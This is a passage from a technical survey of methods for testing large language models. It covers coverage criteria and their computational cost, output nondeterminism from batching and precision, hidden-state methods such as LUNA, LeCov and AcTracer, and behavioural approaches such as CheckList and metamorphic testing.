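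| Neuron coverage | $n$ | 100 | 4,096 |
| Boundary coverage | $3n$ | 300 | 12,288 |
| k-multisection coverage, $k=100$ | $102n$ | 10,200 | 417,792 |
| NLC (covariances) | $n^2$ | 10,000 | 16.8 million |
| Three-way combinations | $\binom{n}{3}$ | 161,700 | 11.4 billion |
| Paths through three such layers | $n^3$ | 1 million | 68.7 billion |

The work needed for simple neuron coverage grows in proportion to the number of neurons, so a model 1,000 times as large takes about 1,000 times as much. The work for combination coverage grows much faster. A 4,096-neuron layer is only about 41 times as wide as a 100-neuron layer, but it has about 70,000 times as many three-neuron combinations. Combination coverage measures whether the tests have produced all eight on/off patterns of each combination, which comes to about 92 billion patterns for the larger layer.

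Ren and colleagues classify combination coverage as exponential and exclude it from their experiments. The computation grows exponentially with the size of the combination, but for pairs it grows only with the square of the layer's width, and for trios with the cube. A layer of 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million pairs, roughly half the number of entries in its NLC matrix. So a tester could still check whether any test activates two neurons together, which was the weakness in the red-nosed clown example.

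The criteria that need little computation can run on current hardware. Ren and colleagues used them to guide the generation of 10,000 altered inputs on a server with a few professional graphics cards. For classification tasks, this took about 97 seconds with neuron coverage alone and 265 seconds with three criteria together. For translation and summarization, the times were about 2,146 and 7,702 seconds (a little over two hours). Larger models and longer outputs account for most of the difference.

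Profiling on the training data is harder to scale. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, as Xie and colleagues note. A tester who wants only each neuron's lowest and highest outputs does not have to store all the activations, but still has to run the model on the data. For many models, the developer has not released the data. In practice, testers profile a sample. A smaller sample tends to give narrower ranges, so more ordinary inputs will count as corner cases, and the coverage score then depends partly on sample size. Ren and colleagues concede that researchers currently set the size of these samples by trial and judgement.

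Profiling was already a burden for some older networks. Size alone has not obviously changed how the criteria behave. Ren and colleagues found similar patterns in three models with 110 million to 7 billion parameters (learned weights), though the models also differ in architecture, and leading models are much larger. The computational burden is more serious for formal verification, which tries to prove a property for every possible input.

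### Neurons with many meanings

Criteria that count single neurons assume that a neuron is a meaningful unit to cover. Interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a trained network compute, have found many polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic described a neuron in a small transformer that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

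A common explanation is that a network has more features to represent than neurons. It can fit them by representing each feature as a pattern across many neurons, as long as few features occur at once. Each neuron is then part of several patterns.

Suppose prompts about chemistry set two neurons to (1, 1) and prompts in French set them to (1, −1). With a threshold of 0, one chemistry prompt activates both neurons, so neuron coverage reaches 100% before the tester has tried any French. The first neuron has no single meaning, since it responds to both kinds of prompt. Only the sign of the second neuron distinguishes them, and neuron coverage does not require a test that makes it negative.

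A criterion that tracks how outputs vary is less vulnerable to this problem. On chemistry prompts alone, NLC for these two neurons is 0 because neither neuron's output varies. If the tester adds an equal number of French prompts, the second neuron's variance becomes 1 and NLC rises to 0.25. The example is artificially small, and a higher NLC does not mean that the added prompts are useful tests. But the example does suggest that polysemantic neurons are a stronger objection to counting neurons one at a time than to using internal values in general.

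The problem predates transformers. Researchers had earlier found a neuron in an image classifier that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars.

### Judging a whole text

Song and colleagues treat classification by an RNN as a special case of text generation, in which the network produces one label and stops. They argue that longer outputs create three difficulties: quality depends on the whole text, each step depends on earlier steps, and the range of possible outputs is enormous.

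Whether a generated text is correct can depend on how its parts fit together. For example, an email might propose a meeting on Tuesday and end with "see you on Thursday". Each sentence is acceptable by itself, but they contradict each other, so a tester cannot find the fault by labelling each token correct or incorrect and adding up the results. A tester using a method that attaches a fault to one hidden state or activation pattern has to decide where in the email the fault is.

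The number of possible outputs is easy to calculate. Llama-2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the number of sequences of 20 tokens is

$$32{,}000^{20}\approx 10^{90}$$

Most of these sequences are gibberish, but if only three tokens were plausible at each step, there would still be about 3.5 billion sequences. A large number of possibilities does not by itself defeat a testing method. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 possible brightness levels, so there are about $10^{1{,}888}$ possible images, and testers of digit classifiers never expected to try them all. Those classifiers had only ten outputs, so a person could state the right answer in advance. With a language model, the tester usually cannot list the acceptable answers, and this affects the oracle more than the coverage criterion.

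The dependence between steps leads to a well-known argument about long outputs, which the computer scientist Yann LeCun popularised in 2023. If each token has a probability $e$ of being wrong, and errors occur independently, a text of $T$ tokens is free of errors with probability $(1-e)^T$. For an error rate of one in a thousand and a text of 1,000 tokens,

$$0.999^{1{,}000}\approx 0.37$$

On these assumptions, a model that is right 99.9% of the time at each step would produce a long answer without errors only about a third of the time. Testing single steps would therefore badly overstate its reliability on long answers.

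The calculation is correct, but its assumptions are doubtful because errors in a text are not independent. A model that has written a wrong year may base its next three sentences on it, so errors cluster. If errors always came in groups of ten, with the same average of one error per 1,000 tokens, 90% of texts would contain no errors.

Models can also correct themselves. Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate work before they answer, and these models often return to a step and replace it. Suppose, using invented rates, that a model goes off track with probability 0.001 at each token and, once off track, recovers with probability 0.05. In the long run it is off track a fraction 0.001/(0.001 + 0.05) of the time, or about 2%. Its final answer would then be sound in about 98% of cases, compared with 37% without recovery. Recovery helps only if the tester judges the final answer,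 because a tester who counts every false statement will still count those the model later corrects.

It is also unclear what $e$ measures. Many different tokens can be acceptable at a given point, and a token often becomes wrong only because of what follows it. The estimate is a good reason to test long outputs directly, but it cannot predict how often they will fail.

### Different answers from the same prompt

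A test is easiest to interpret if it gives the same result when repeated. Sampling is random by design, so testers often set the temperature, which controls that randomness, to zero. This gives greedy decoding, but results still vary somewhat between runs.

Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the sum. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A common explanation for varying answers is that the many processors on a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, and their results are added in that order.

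Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues that this explanation is mostly wrong. Repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave identical results, and the usual computation for generating text includes no operations whose order depends on which processor finishes first. The article attributes the variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the software splits up its sums according to the size of the batch, which varies with how busy the server is. A user can therefore get different answers to the same prompt, although the server would return the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests again.

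The differences are tiny, and they change the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared the tokens that a small model with 500 million parameters chose when it processed each sequence alone and in a batch of 32. The choice changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of steps where the scores of the top two tokens differed by less than 0.05. Running the sequences alone a second time changed nothing.

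Numerical precision made a large difference. In another run, the chosen token changed at 45 steps in one 16-bit format, at 320 in bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format, and at none in 32-bit format. On a set of school maths problems, 53.8% of the answers generated in bfloat16 differed somewhere between the two conditions. The accumulation formula works better here than it did for errors of content, because a single changed token makes two texts different, whatever tokens follow. With changes at 320 of 32,640 steps, about 1%, the formula predicts that 55% of 80-token answers would differ.

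A tester can easily miss the effect of batching because it appears only in some batches and at some sequence lengths. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a trial in which one prompt to Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, ran alone and in four kinds of batch. Only the batch of eight gave a different answer, starting at token 58. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching affected more than half of the steps at a sequence length of 256 and none at 512, because of how the software handled those sizes.

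Fixing the random seed does not solve this problem. A seed controls sampling, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, while the numerical differences come from the serving system. Developers can remove them by making the order of addition independent of the batch, but this slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for its version, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repeatability a "tractable engineering problem", which is fair for testers who run the model themselves. Testers who reach a model through a company's servers usually cannot control the batch, so they have to repeat each test and report how often it fails.

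### What was already true of older systems

Part of the argument from attention, scale and text generation compares language models with classifiers and attributes the difference to transformers, but RNNs also generated text. Google's translation service began using an RNN in 2016, and it wrote each translation one token at a time, based on the tokens before it. A sentence usually has several good translations, so testers of these systems already lacked a single correct output to check against. Ren and colleagues cite a 2019 study on testing neural translation in industry.

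Many RNN translators also had a form of attention, which researchers added in 2014. While translating, the network could use a stored state for every word of the source sentence, so its memory grew with the length of the input. Plain RNNs had the fixed-size state that suits a Markov chain, but some RNNs had lost it before the transformer existed. Self-attention extended this by letting every token draw on all earlier tokens in every layer.

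Size, polysemantic neurons, the unclear definition of a neuron and numerical variation are all differences of degree between language models and image classifiers. For example, a server that classifies images in batches can produce the same rounding differences as one that generates text, but they can change only one label per image. In a long answer they can change any of hundreds of tokens, and each changed token alters the input to every later step.

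The differences of kind are the growing memory and the absence of a fixed set of labels. Because the memory grows, there is no longer a justification for treating the latest state as a complete summary, though an incomplete summary may still help to detect faults. The absence of labels is a more serious problem. DeepXplore counts two different outputs as evidence of an error, but two language models can word the same correct answer differently. The version of surprise adequacy for classifiers needs a predicted class, so it is undefined for free text. Both methods can still test a language model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, because the output is then a label. Both would also have failed on an RNN translator, because they cannot handle open-ended output from any architecture.

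## The view that testing should look inside the model

A tester can learn very little about the cause of an error from the wrong answer alone. If a model gives 1915 as the year the Titanic sank, the text does not show whether the model lacks the date, has confused two ships, or ranked 1912 a close second. Some researchers want to inspect a language model's hidden states, attention and output probabilities, much as a programmer would pause a faulty program to inspect its variables.

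A model produces internal values for every token, so they could show where an answer started to go wrong, which a verdict on the whole text cannot do. They may also contain information that never appears in the text. *AcTracer* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for choosing test questions, cites several studies that found signs of truthfulness and knowledge in hidden states. Building a detector that reads these states requires labelled answers, but the finished detector could check answers to questions that have no reference answer.

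Looking inside the model could also save work. The recorded states are the same whatever the tester is worried about, so one set of tools could serve several concerns, with different labels for each. Song and colleagues make this argument for LUNA, which they call a universal framework. They criticize earlier quality analysis of neural networks for typically dealing with one concern at a time.

### How LUNA scores an answer

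LUNA adapts the state abstraction that Du and colleagues used on RNNs. It works as follows.

1. The tester runs the model on data chosen for the concern, and records each text's trace, here the outputs of the decoder blocks (the transformer layers) at successive tokens.
2. Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses each state. Song and colleagues kept 3, 5 or 10 directions when they planned to use a grid, and 512, 1,024 or 2,048 when they planned to use clusters.
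3. The tester divides the compressed space into abstract states. A grid cuts each direction into 5, 10 or 15 equal intervals. Clustering instead sorts the states into 200, 400 or 600 groups of similar states, using one of two standard algorithms, K-means or a Gaussian mixture model.
4. The tester builds a model of the moves between abstract states. This is either a Markov chain, as in the RNN work, or a hidden Markov model, which treats the abstract states as visible signs of a further set of unobserved states. A fitting procedure adjusts the probabilities of the hidden Markov model to make the recorded traces as likely as possible.
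5. The tester attaches a score to the states or the moves. For hallucination, the score of an abstract state is the average truth label of the recorded states in it. For altered inputs, LUNA uses the probabilities of the moves.
6. To check a new text, LUNA averages the scores along its trace. A low average suggests a fault.

Suppose a tester has four labelled answers of five tokens each, and the partition has only two abstract states, A and B.

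| Answer | Trace | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A A A A B | True (1) |
| 2 | A A B A A | True (1) |
| 3 | B B B B A | False (0) |
| 4 | B B A B B | False (0) |

State A occurs ten times, eight of them in true answers, so its score is 0.8. State B gets 0.2. Of the eight moves that start in A, five stay there and three go to B, so the Markov chain gives these moves probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. Moves that start in B have a 0.625 probability of staying there and a 0.375 probability of going to A.

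A new answer has the trace A A B B B. Its score is

$$\frac{0.8+0.8+0.2+0.2+0.2}{5}=0.44$$

With a threshold of 0.5, LUNA would flag it, and the drop at the third token would suggest where to look. The average can also hide a fault. An answer with 17 tokens in A and three in B scores 0.71 and passes, even if the three tokens in B are a wrong date.

This calculation ignores the probabilities of the moves. A A B B B and B A B A B each have two As and three Bs, so both score 0.44. (With a grid, LUNA can use windows of two or three successive states, which restores some of the order.) A good hallucination score from the Markov-chain version is therefore weak evidence that a Markov chain describes text generation, a question that self-attention raised. The moves do matter for altered inputs. When traces are scored by their moves, A A B B B gets 0.56 and B A B A B gets 0.375. If the chain came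 from ordinary inputs, the lower score would mean that the sequence was less familiar.

Song and colleagues illustrate hallucination detection with the question "Which is denser, water vapor or air?" The model answered that water vapor is denser, which is false. They print the beginning and end of the trace:

| Abstract state | 199 | 5 | … | 159 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.12 | 0.23 | … | 0.01 | 0.15 |

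The average over the whole trace is 0.04, so LUNA flags the answer. State 159 occurs at the word "denser", and Song and colleagues conclude that the model became abnormal there.

The numbers don't support such a precise location. The four printed scores average 0.13, so the omitted ones must be near zero to bring the average down to 0.04. All the omitted states come before "denser", so the scores had dropped before the model reached that word. Even the first state scored only 0.12. Nobody labelled individual words either. State 159 has a low score because nearly all the answers that passed through it were false. That is a reason to inspect that part of the answer, but it doesn't explain the error.

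### What LUNA detected

Song and colleagues tested LUNA on three models, Alpaca-7B, Llama-2-7B and CodeLlama-13B, with seven datasets and 180 combinations of settings, using more than 6,300 hours of processor time. For each combination, they first tested whether transition probabilities differed significantly between normal and abnormal cases, then measured how well LUNA detected the abnormal ones.

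| Abnormal case | Dataset | Model | Settings with a significant difference | Mean ROC AUC | Best ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restyled input | SST-2 | Alpaca | 51% | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Restyled input | SST-2 | Llama-2 | 50% | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Adversarial input | AdvGLUE++ | Alpaca | 51% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Adversarial input | AdvGLUE++ | Llama-2 | 51% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| False answer | TruthfulQA | Alpaca | 20% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
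| False answer | TruthfulQA | Llama-2 | 33% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Failed program | HumanEval | CodeLlama | 64% | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Failed program | MBPP | CodeLlama | 49% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Bad code summary | CodeSearchNet-Java | CodeLlama | 36% | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Bad code summary | TL-CodeSum | CodeLlama | 35% | 0.70 | 0.74 |

With a mean of 0.67, LUNA ranked a false answer as more suspicious than a true one about two times out of three. The hidden states evidently contain some information about faults, but a typical setting extracts little of it. The five best settings for every task used Markov chains. Song and colleagues suggest that hidden Markov models did worse because they add a second layer of abstraction.

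The means are hard to interpret because they cover only the settings that passed the significance test, so a tester who picked a setting blind would not know what to expect. For Alpaca on TruthfulQA, about 36 of the 180 settings passed. If the other 144 did no better than guessing, the mean over all settings would be 0.53. They may have done better, since the test concerned transition probabilities and the hallucination score uses the scores of states. The two are only loosely connected. When Song and colleagues plotted the transition probabilities, normal and abnormal cases looked more alike on TL-CodeSum than on any other dataset, yet its mean ROC AUC was the highest in the table.

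The best results have the opposite problem, because identifying the best setting requires the test results. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and about 115 settings passed the significance test there. The top five reached between 0.88 and 0.90 while the mean was 0.69, so some of their advantage could be luck. Song and colleagues propose choosing settings by other measures, such as how closely the scores of the abstract states match the labels. On the four coding tasks, this procedure picked settings that matched the best ROC AUC. But Song and colleagues had chosen these measures for their correlation with ROC AUC on the same tasks, so the procedure still needs testing on new ones.

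The labels limit the results further. In the tests with restyled and adversarial inputs, any altered input counts as abnormal, whatever the model's output. SST-2 consists of film-review sentences, and the altered versions include imitations of Shakespeare. A model that still recognises a favourable review in Shakespearean English is robust, but a perfect detector in this experiment would flag the sentence anyway. The experiment therefore measures whether LUNA detects unusual inputs rather than failures of robustness.

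The grids that worked best on adversarial inputs fit this reading. Three of the five best settings for Alpaca used 10 billion cells, although the dataset has only 11,484 texts. Nearly all the cells must be empty, so a chain of this kind probably works mainly as a record of which states have occurred before.

For hallucination, the truth labels on TruthfulQA came from a version of GPT-3 trained to judge such answers, and those for code summaries came from GPT-3.5. A detector can score well by matching these models' labels, including the wrong ones. The labels for generated programs are more objective, because a program either passes the dataset's tests or fails. However, Song and colleagues count every failure as a hallucination, including ordinary bugs that few people would call hallucinations, such as a loop that stops one step too early.

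Song and colleagues argue that LUNA is more flexible than SAPLMA, a classifier trained directly on hidden states to separate true statements from false ones, because LUNA covers more tasks and can run while the model is still generating text. But they report no results comparing the two. That comparison is the most useful missing experiment, because without it, it is unclear whether LUNA's grids, clusters and chains add anything to what a plain classifier could learn from the same hidden states.

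Testers can use the same procedure for different concerns, but they need a new detector for each one. With Llama-2, the best detector of restyled inputs used 2,048 directions and 200 clusters, while the best detector of adversarial inputs used five directions and a grid of about 760,000 cells. Testers need labelled examples to choose between such settings, and they have to choose again for each concern and model.

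### Measuring how much of a model the tests reach

LUNA evaluates single texts. Xie and colleagues use the model's internal values to evaluate a whole set of tests. Their LeCov has nine coverage criteria in three groups.

| Group | Values recorded at each step | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The output vector of each attention head | Mean, variance, skewness (how lopsided the values are), kurtosis (how extreme the outliers are) |
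| Neurons | The outputs of feed-forward neurons | Above a threshold at any step, above it at more than $r$ steps, among the $k$ most active in the layer |
| Uncertainty | The probabilities for the next token | Entropy, likelihood |

The attention criteria apply k-multisection coverage to a one-number summary of each head's output. With $A$ for the set of heads, $\phi_a^t(x)$ for the output of head $a$ at step $t$ on prompt $x$, and $\kappa$ for the chosen summary,

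$$\mathrm{Cov}_\kappa(\mathcal{X})=\frac{\sum_{a\in A}|\{S_i^a:\ \kappa(\phi_a^t(x))\in S_i^a\ \text{for some }x\in\mathcal{X}\text{ and some }t\}|}{k\,|A|}$$

Using four summaries recovers some of the information that each one loses. For example, the outputs (2, 2, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 1, 5) both have a mean of 2, but their variances are 0 and 3.

Among the neuron criteria, instant top-k coverage extends DeepGauge's top-k neuron coverage to generated text. A neuron counts if it is among the $k$ most active in its layer at any step:

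$$\mathrm{ITNC}(\mathcal{X},k)=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{x,\,l,\,t}\mathrm{top}(x,l,t,k)\right|}{|N|}$$

The uncertainty criteria look at how evenly the model spreads its probability over the next token. Entropy measures this as $H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$. If the model gives two tokens 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If it gives three tokens 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the entropy is 1.57 bits. The tester again divides the range into sections:

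$$\mathrm{KMEC}(\mathcal{X})=\frac{|\{S_i:\ H(x,t)\in S_i\ \text{for some }x\in\mathcal{X}\text{ and some }t\}|}{k}$$

With four one-bit sections, those two steps would cover two of them. A good test set by this criterion includes moments of both high and low model confidence.

Xie and colleagues first checked whether coverage reflects variety. They generated sets of 1,000 prompts from 100 starting questions in TruthfulQA, varying the number of categories the starting questions came from. In Llama-2-7B, instant top-k coverage rose from 19% with one category to 32% with all of them. Every set had the same number of prompts, so extra tests cannot explain this increase, as they might the DeepGauge results on images. There were exceptions, such as a slight fall in Llama-2-13B's variance coverage, from 7.5% to 7.1%, when a second category was added.

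Testers can also use the criteria to decide which tests to run first. Xie and colleagues ranked prompts by the coverage each one achieved and took the top 5%, 10% and 15%, hoping to catch more faults early. They report mean absolute error, so lower is better. On the model Vicuna with questions from NQ-Open, a collection of real search queries, the criterion that requires repeated activation had an error of 0.48, against about 0.56 for random selection. But no criterion was reliable everywhere. Likelihood coverage had the lowest error of any criterion on Llama-2-7B with TruthfulQA, at 0.41, but on the same model with NQ-Open its error was about 0.71, worse than random selection. Xie and colleagues recommend starting with the attention and neuron criteria and trying others as the model nears deployment. Testers would still need labelled faults to find out which criterion suits their model.

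The last use is to search for new faults, in a loop much like TensorFuzz's. The program alters prompts by replacing a word with a synonym, deleting or inserting a word, swapping two words, or adding punctuation. If an altered prompt gets a sound answer but raises coverage, the program keeps it to alter again.

On Llama-2-7B, an average of 76% of the prompts generated in this way triggered a fault, compared with 57% for the competing methods. On Vicuna, the figures were 49% and 43%. One of the competing methods used the same loop but chose at random which prompts to keep. On Llama-2-7B with NQ-Open, it reached 60%, while the loop guided by the simplest neuron criterion (activation above a threshold at any step) reached 86%.

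That criterion gave the best results in six of eight combinations of model and dataset. This is puzzling because its coverage also rises fastest, with prompts from a single category of question covering 83% to 91% of neurons. Once nearly every neuron is covered, the criterion can distinguish few new prompts from old ones, so it is hard to see how it could keep guiding a search.

The alterations also cast some doubt on the failure counts. Deleting "never" from "Which planet has never had a visit from a spacecraft?" changes the right answer, and swapping words can produce a question with no answer. Some of the recorded failures may therefore be reasonable replies to damaged questions. Here too, a language model judged the answers. It was trained for TruthfulQA but also judged answers to questions from other datasets. The people who proposed the criteria ran these tests themselves. *Unraveling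 the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) investigates the separate question of whether neuron coverage reveals errors in general.

### Choosing which answers to label

AcTracer uses hidden states for the more modest purpose of estimating a model's accuracy when only some of its answers can be marked. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's answers to 1,000 test questions is correct, but can pay experts to mark only 100. Marking a random 100 gives an unbiased estimate, but the estimate varies with which answers are drawn. If the developer could first sort the questions into groups on which the model performs similarly, marking a few answers from each group would be enough. If the answers in each group were all right or all wrong, marking one per group would give the exact share.

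To form the groups, AcTracer records the hidden state in a middle layer just before the model produces its first token. It compresses these states with PCA and sorts the questions into clusters of equal size. It chooses the number of clusters beyond which adding more would make the groups only slightly tighter.

After taking two questions from each cluster, AcTracer repeatedly picks the cluster with the highest value of

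$$B_k=\frac{w_k}{T_k}\left(\sigma_k+\frac{2\beta}{\sqrt{T_k}}\right)$$

where $w_k$ is the cluster's size, $T_k$ is the number of its answers already marked and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of those marks. The idea is to spend more of the budget where the results are mixed. The term with $\beta$ is a bonus for clusters that the tester knows little about.

Within the cluster, AcTracer picks the question that keeps the sample's confidence scores as similar as possible to those of the whole cluster. If half the cluster's answers have a confidence above 0.8, about half the sample should too. The final estimate is the average of the clusters' sample accuracies, weighted by cluster size. Four equal clusters with sample accuracies of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 would give an estimate of 0.6.

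The bonus is large compared with the standard deviation it corrects. With a budget of 100 marks, the recommended formula makes $\beta$ about 4.6, so after ten marks from a cluster the bonus is about 2.9, while the standard deviation of right-or-wrong marks can hardly exceed 0.5. If the clusters are of equal size, AcTracer will therefore mostly sample from them in turn, whatever the results. This may explain why, when Huang, Song and colleagues removed the three main components one at a time, the rule for choosing clusters made the least difference. The search for the number of clusters made the most difference. On HumanEval with Code Llama, fixing the number at eight more than tripled the error.

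They compared AcTracer with five other selection methods on five models, with budgets from 5% to 50% of the questions. They measured the area under the curve of estimation error against budget, so lower is better (they abbreviate it to AUC, but it is not ROC AUC). AcTracer had the lowest error in 26 of 32 cases.

| Model and dataset | AcTracer | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, AGIEval (exam questions) | 0.0101 | 0.0152 |
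| Llama-3, NQ-Open | 0.0158 | 0.0252 |
| Code Llama, HumanEval | 0.0300 | 0.0418 |
| Qwen2.5, HumanEval | 0.0565 | 0.0411 |
| Qwen2.5, TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.0039 | 0.0092 |
| Llama-2, TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.0232 | 0.0111 |

The budgets suggest that the curve's horizontal axis is the share of questions marked. If so, dividing the area under the curve by its width of 0.45 gives the average relative error. For Llama-2 on AGIEval that is about 2%, so an accuracy of 50% would typically be estimated at between 49% and 51%.

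The five rivals do not include plain random sampling, although Huang, Song and colleagues call it a common baseline. If Code Llama solves about 40% of the HumanEval problems, a rough calculation puts random sampling's score on this measure at around 0.054. AcTracer's 0.030 is clearly better, but four of the five rivals scored 0.056 or worse, so beating those four is not much of an achievement in itself.

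The last two rows of the table matter most for hallucination. AcTracer estimated truthfulness very accurately for Qwen2.5 but had twice the error of the best rival for Llama-2. Confidence seems to explain part of this difference. When Huang, Song and colleagues stopped using confidence to pick questions within clusters, the error for Qwen2.5 became about five times as large, while the error for Llama-2 fell by 16%. They suggest that confidence is correlated with truthfulness in some models but not in others. A tester would not know in advance whether this was true of a new model.

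AcTracer reduces the amount of marking but doesn't save computation, because it needs hidden states and confidence scores for every question in the pool. It also produces only an average for the pool, so users can't use it to identify which answers to distrust.

AcTracer comes largely from the same group of researchers as LUNA and LeCov, so the evidence for the three methods is not independent.

### From neurons to directions and learned features

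Single neurons often have several unrelated meanings, and newer criteria are designed to address this problem. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of examples to find directions in the hidden states that correspond to safety-related concepts, then measures coverage along those directions instead of over individual neurons.

Another approach learns the units from data. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active at once. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form. From a hidden state $h$ with $D$ numbers, the autoencoder computes a code $z$ with many more numbers, then reconstructs the state as $\hat h$:

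$$z=f(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=g(W_d z+b_d)$$

Training adjusts the weights so that $\hat h$ is close to $h$ while most of $z$ stays at zero. The language model itself does not change.

In the earlier example with two neurons, prompts about chemistry produced (1, 1) and prompts in French produced (1, −1), so one chemistry prompt was enough for full neuron coverage. An autoencoder could learn one feature that computes $\max(0,\ 0.5n_1+0.5n_2)$ and another that computes $\max(0,\ 0.5n_1-0.5n_2)$. It would encode chemistry prompts as (1, 0) and French prompts as (0, 1). Chemistry prompts alone would therefore cover only half the features, and the tester would need a French prompt to cover the other half.

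*Less is Enough* (2026) defines coverage in this way, over the features relevant to a task, and uses it to generate varied data rather than to find faults. It contrasts this measure with clustering hidden states, which can only approximate which features the data has reached, and proves that coverage measured on the features themselves is exact. The proof is sound, but the result is modest because it follows from defining coverage by those features. It does not establish that the autoencoder has learned the right features, or that inputs which activate a new feature are more likely to expose an error.

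Learned features could still help explain why an answer went wrong, which LUNA leaves open. A researcher can find out what a feature represents by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly. They can also change the hidden state along the feature's direction and see whether the answer changes. If weakening one feature turned a false answer into a true one, that would be evidence about what caused the error, whereas LUNA's scores only show which states tend to accompany false answers.

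### Access to the internals

All of these methods need values that most users of commercial models never see, so those users cannot apply them to such models, however well the methods work elsewhere. Song and colleagues acknowledge that LUNA depends on open models for this reason.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the learned weights, partly solve this problem. Anyone with suitable hardware can record their hidden states, and every experiment described here used such models. Song and colleagues, however, chose models partly for affordable deployment, which is one reason they tested models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. A detector built on an open model also cannot be transferred directly to a closed one, because the 300th number in one model's hidden state has no counterpart in another's. The clusters, chains and scores have to be built again.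 At least some of this rebuilding is also needed after a developer retrains a model, whereas a set of questions with known answers can be reused in both cases.

AcTracer suits developers well because they can look inside their own models. Huang, Song and colleagues describe a routine in which a developer first has a language model judge a system's answers and then, if something looks wrong, uses AcTracer to choose which answers people should check. The objection about access still applies to outsiders who want to verify the developer's claims, because they would have to take the internal measurements on trust.

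A developer could also give outside evaluators access to hidden states without handing over the weights. The full states for a 200-token answer in Llama-7B come to about 26 million numbers, which is manageable. The evaluators would need a large sample of full states to build a partition, but after that the developer's servers could return just the cell or cluster number for each token. The evaluators would still depend on the developer to run the same model for them as for the public. This would help a few trusted evaluators, but not an ordinary company that wants to test a model it buys access to.

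LeCov's uncertainty criteria need less access to the model than other methods. They require only next-token probabilities, which some commercial services return for at least the most likely candidates, so they are borderline white-box methods. One of them, likelihood coverage, was both the best criterion and one of the worst in different comparisons on the same model.

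## The view that testing should rely on behaviour alone

People who use a language model see only its answers. If a medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose, normal-looking hidden states do not help the patient. On the behavioural view, testers should therefore judge a model by what it does and can ignore how it computes the result.

With this approach, anyone who can send prompts to a model can test it, even if the developer keeps the weights secret. Testers can also reuse the tests on later models, because a question and a rule for judging the answer work on any system that accepts text. The approach avoids the difficulties that self-attention causes for neuron criteria, because nobody has to decide what counts as a neuron.

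### Test suites organised by capability

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method called CheckList for testing language software in this way. The tester draws up a table with a row for each capability, such as vocabulary, negation, or understanding the order of events, and a column for each of three types of test. The examples below come from the paper's tests of Google's commercial service for sentiment analysis, which rates how positive or negative a text is.

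| Test type | Capability | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: a simple case with a known answer | Negation | "I didn't love the food" is negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance: a change that should not affect the output | Names | Replacing one place name with another in a tweet should not change its sentiment | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation: a change with a predictable effect | Vocabulary | Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make it more positive | 34.6% |

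Only the first type needs known correct answers, and a template can supply them. For example, a template with slots for five negations, ten positive verbs and 20 nouns produces 1,000 sentences, all with negative sentiment.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran the same tests on commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and on the transformers BERT and RoBERTa. RoBERTa was 94.8% accurate on a standard benchmark, but it failed 30.2% of tests with sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". Each of the commercial services failed at least 98% of these tests.

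Some failures depend on the tester's conventions. Ribeiro and colleagues counted an output as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds. RoBERTa failed 81.8% of their tests with neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", but its training data had only positive and negative labels, so it had never learned to produce outputs in that range.

### Relations in place of right answers

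Invariance and directional tests are forms of metamorphic testing. The tester alters a source input to make a follow-up input, then compares the two outputs. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* treats a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of a correct system, so a violation indicates a fault. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) says only that a violation "may indicate" incorrect or unreliable results.

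The right description depends on the relation and the input. The last column of the next table shows how often three models violated each relation in experiments from *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025). The examples are illustrative, and the rates cover different mixtures of tasks.

| Change and expected result | A violation that proves an error | A violation that is only a signal | Violations |
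|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: same answer | "Who wrote *Emma*?" and "Who is the author of *Emma*?" get different names | Changing "great" to "superb" raises a film review's sentiment score, perhaps rightly | 17% |
| Negation: different answer | The model calls both "91 is prime" and "91 is not prime" true | A text says only that a man is at a bus stop, and the model answers "cannot tell" both to "he is going to work" and to "he is not going to work" | 27% |
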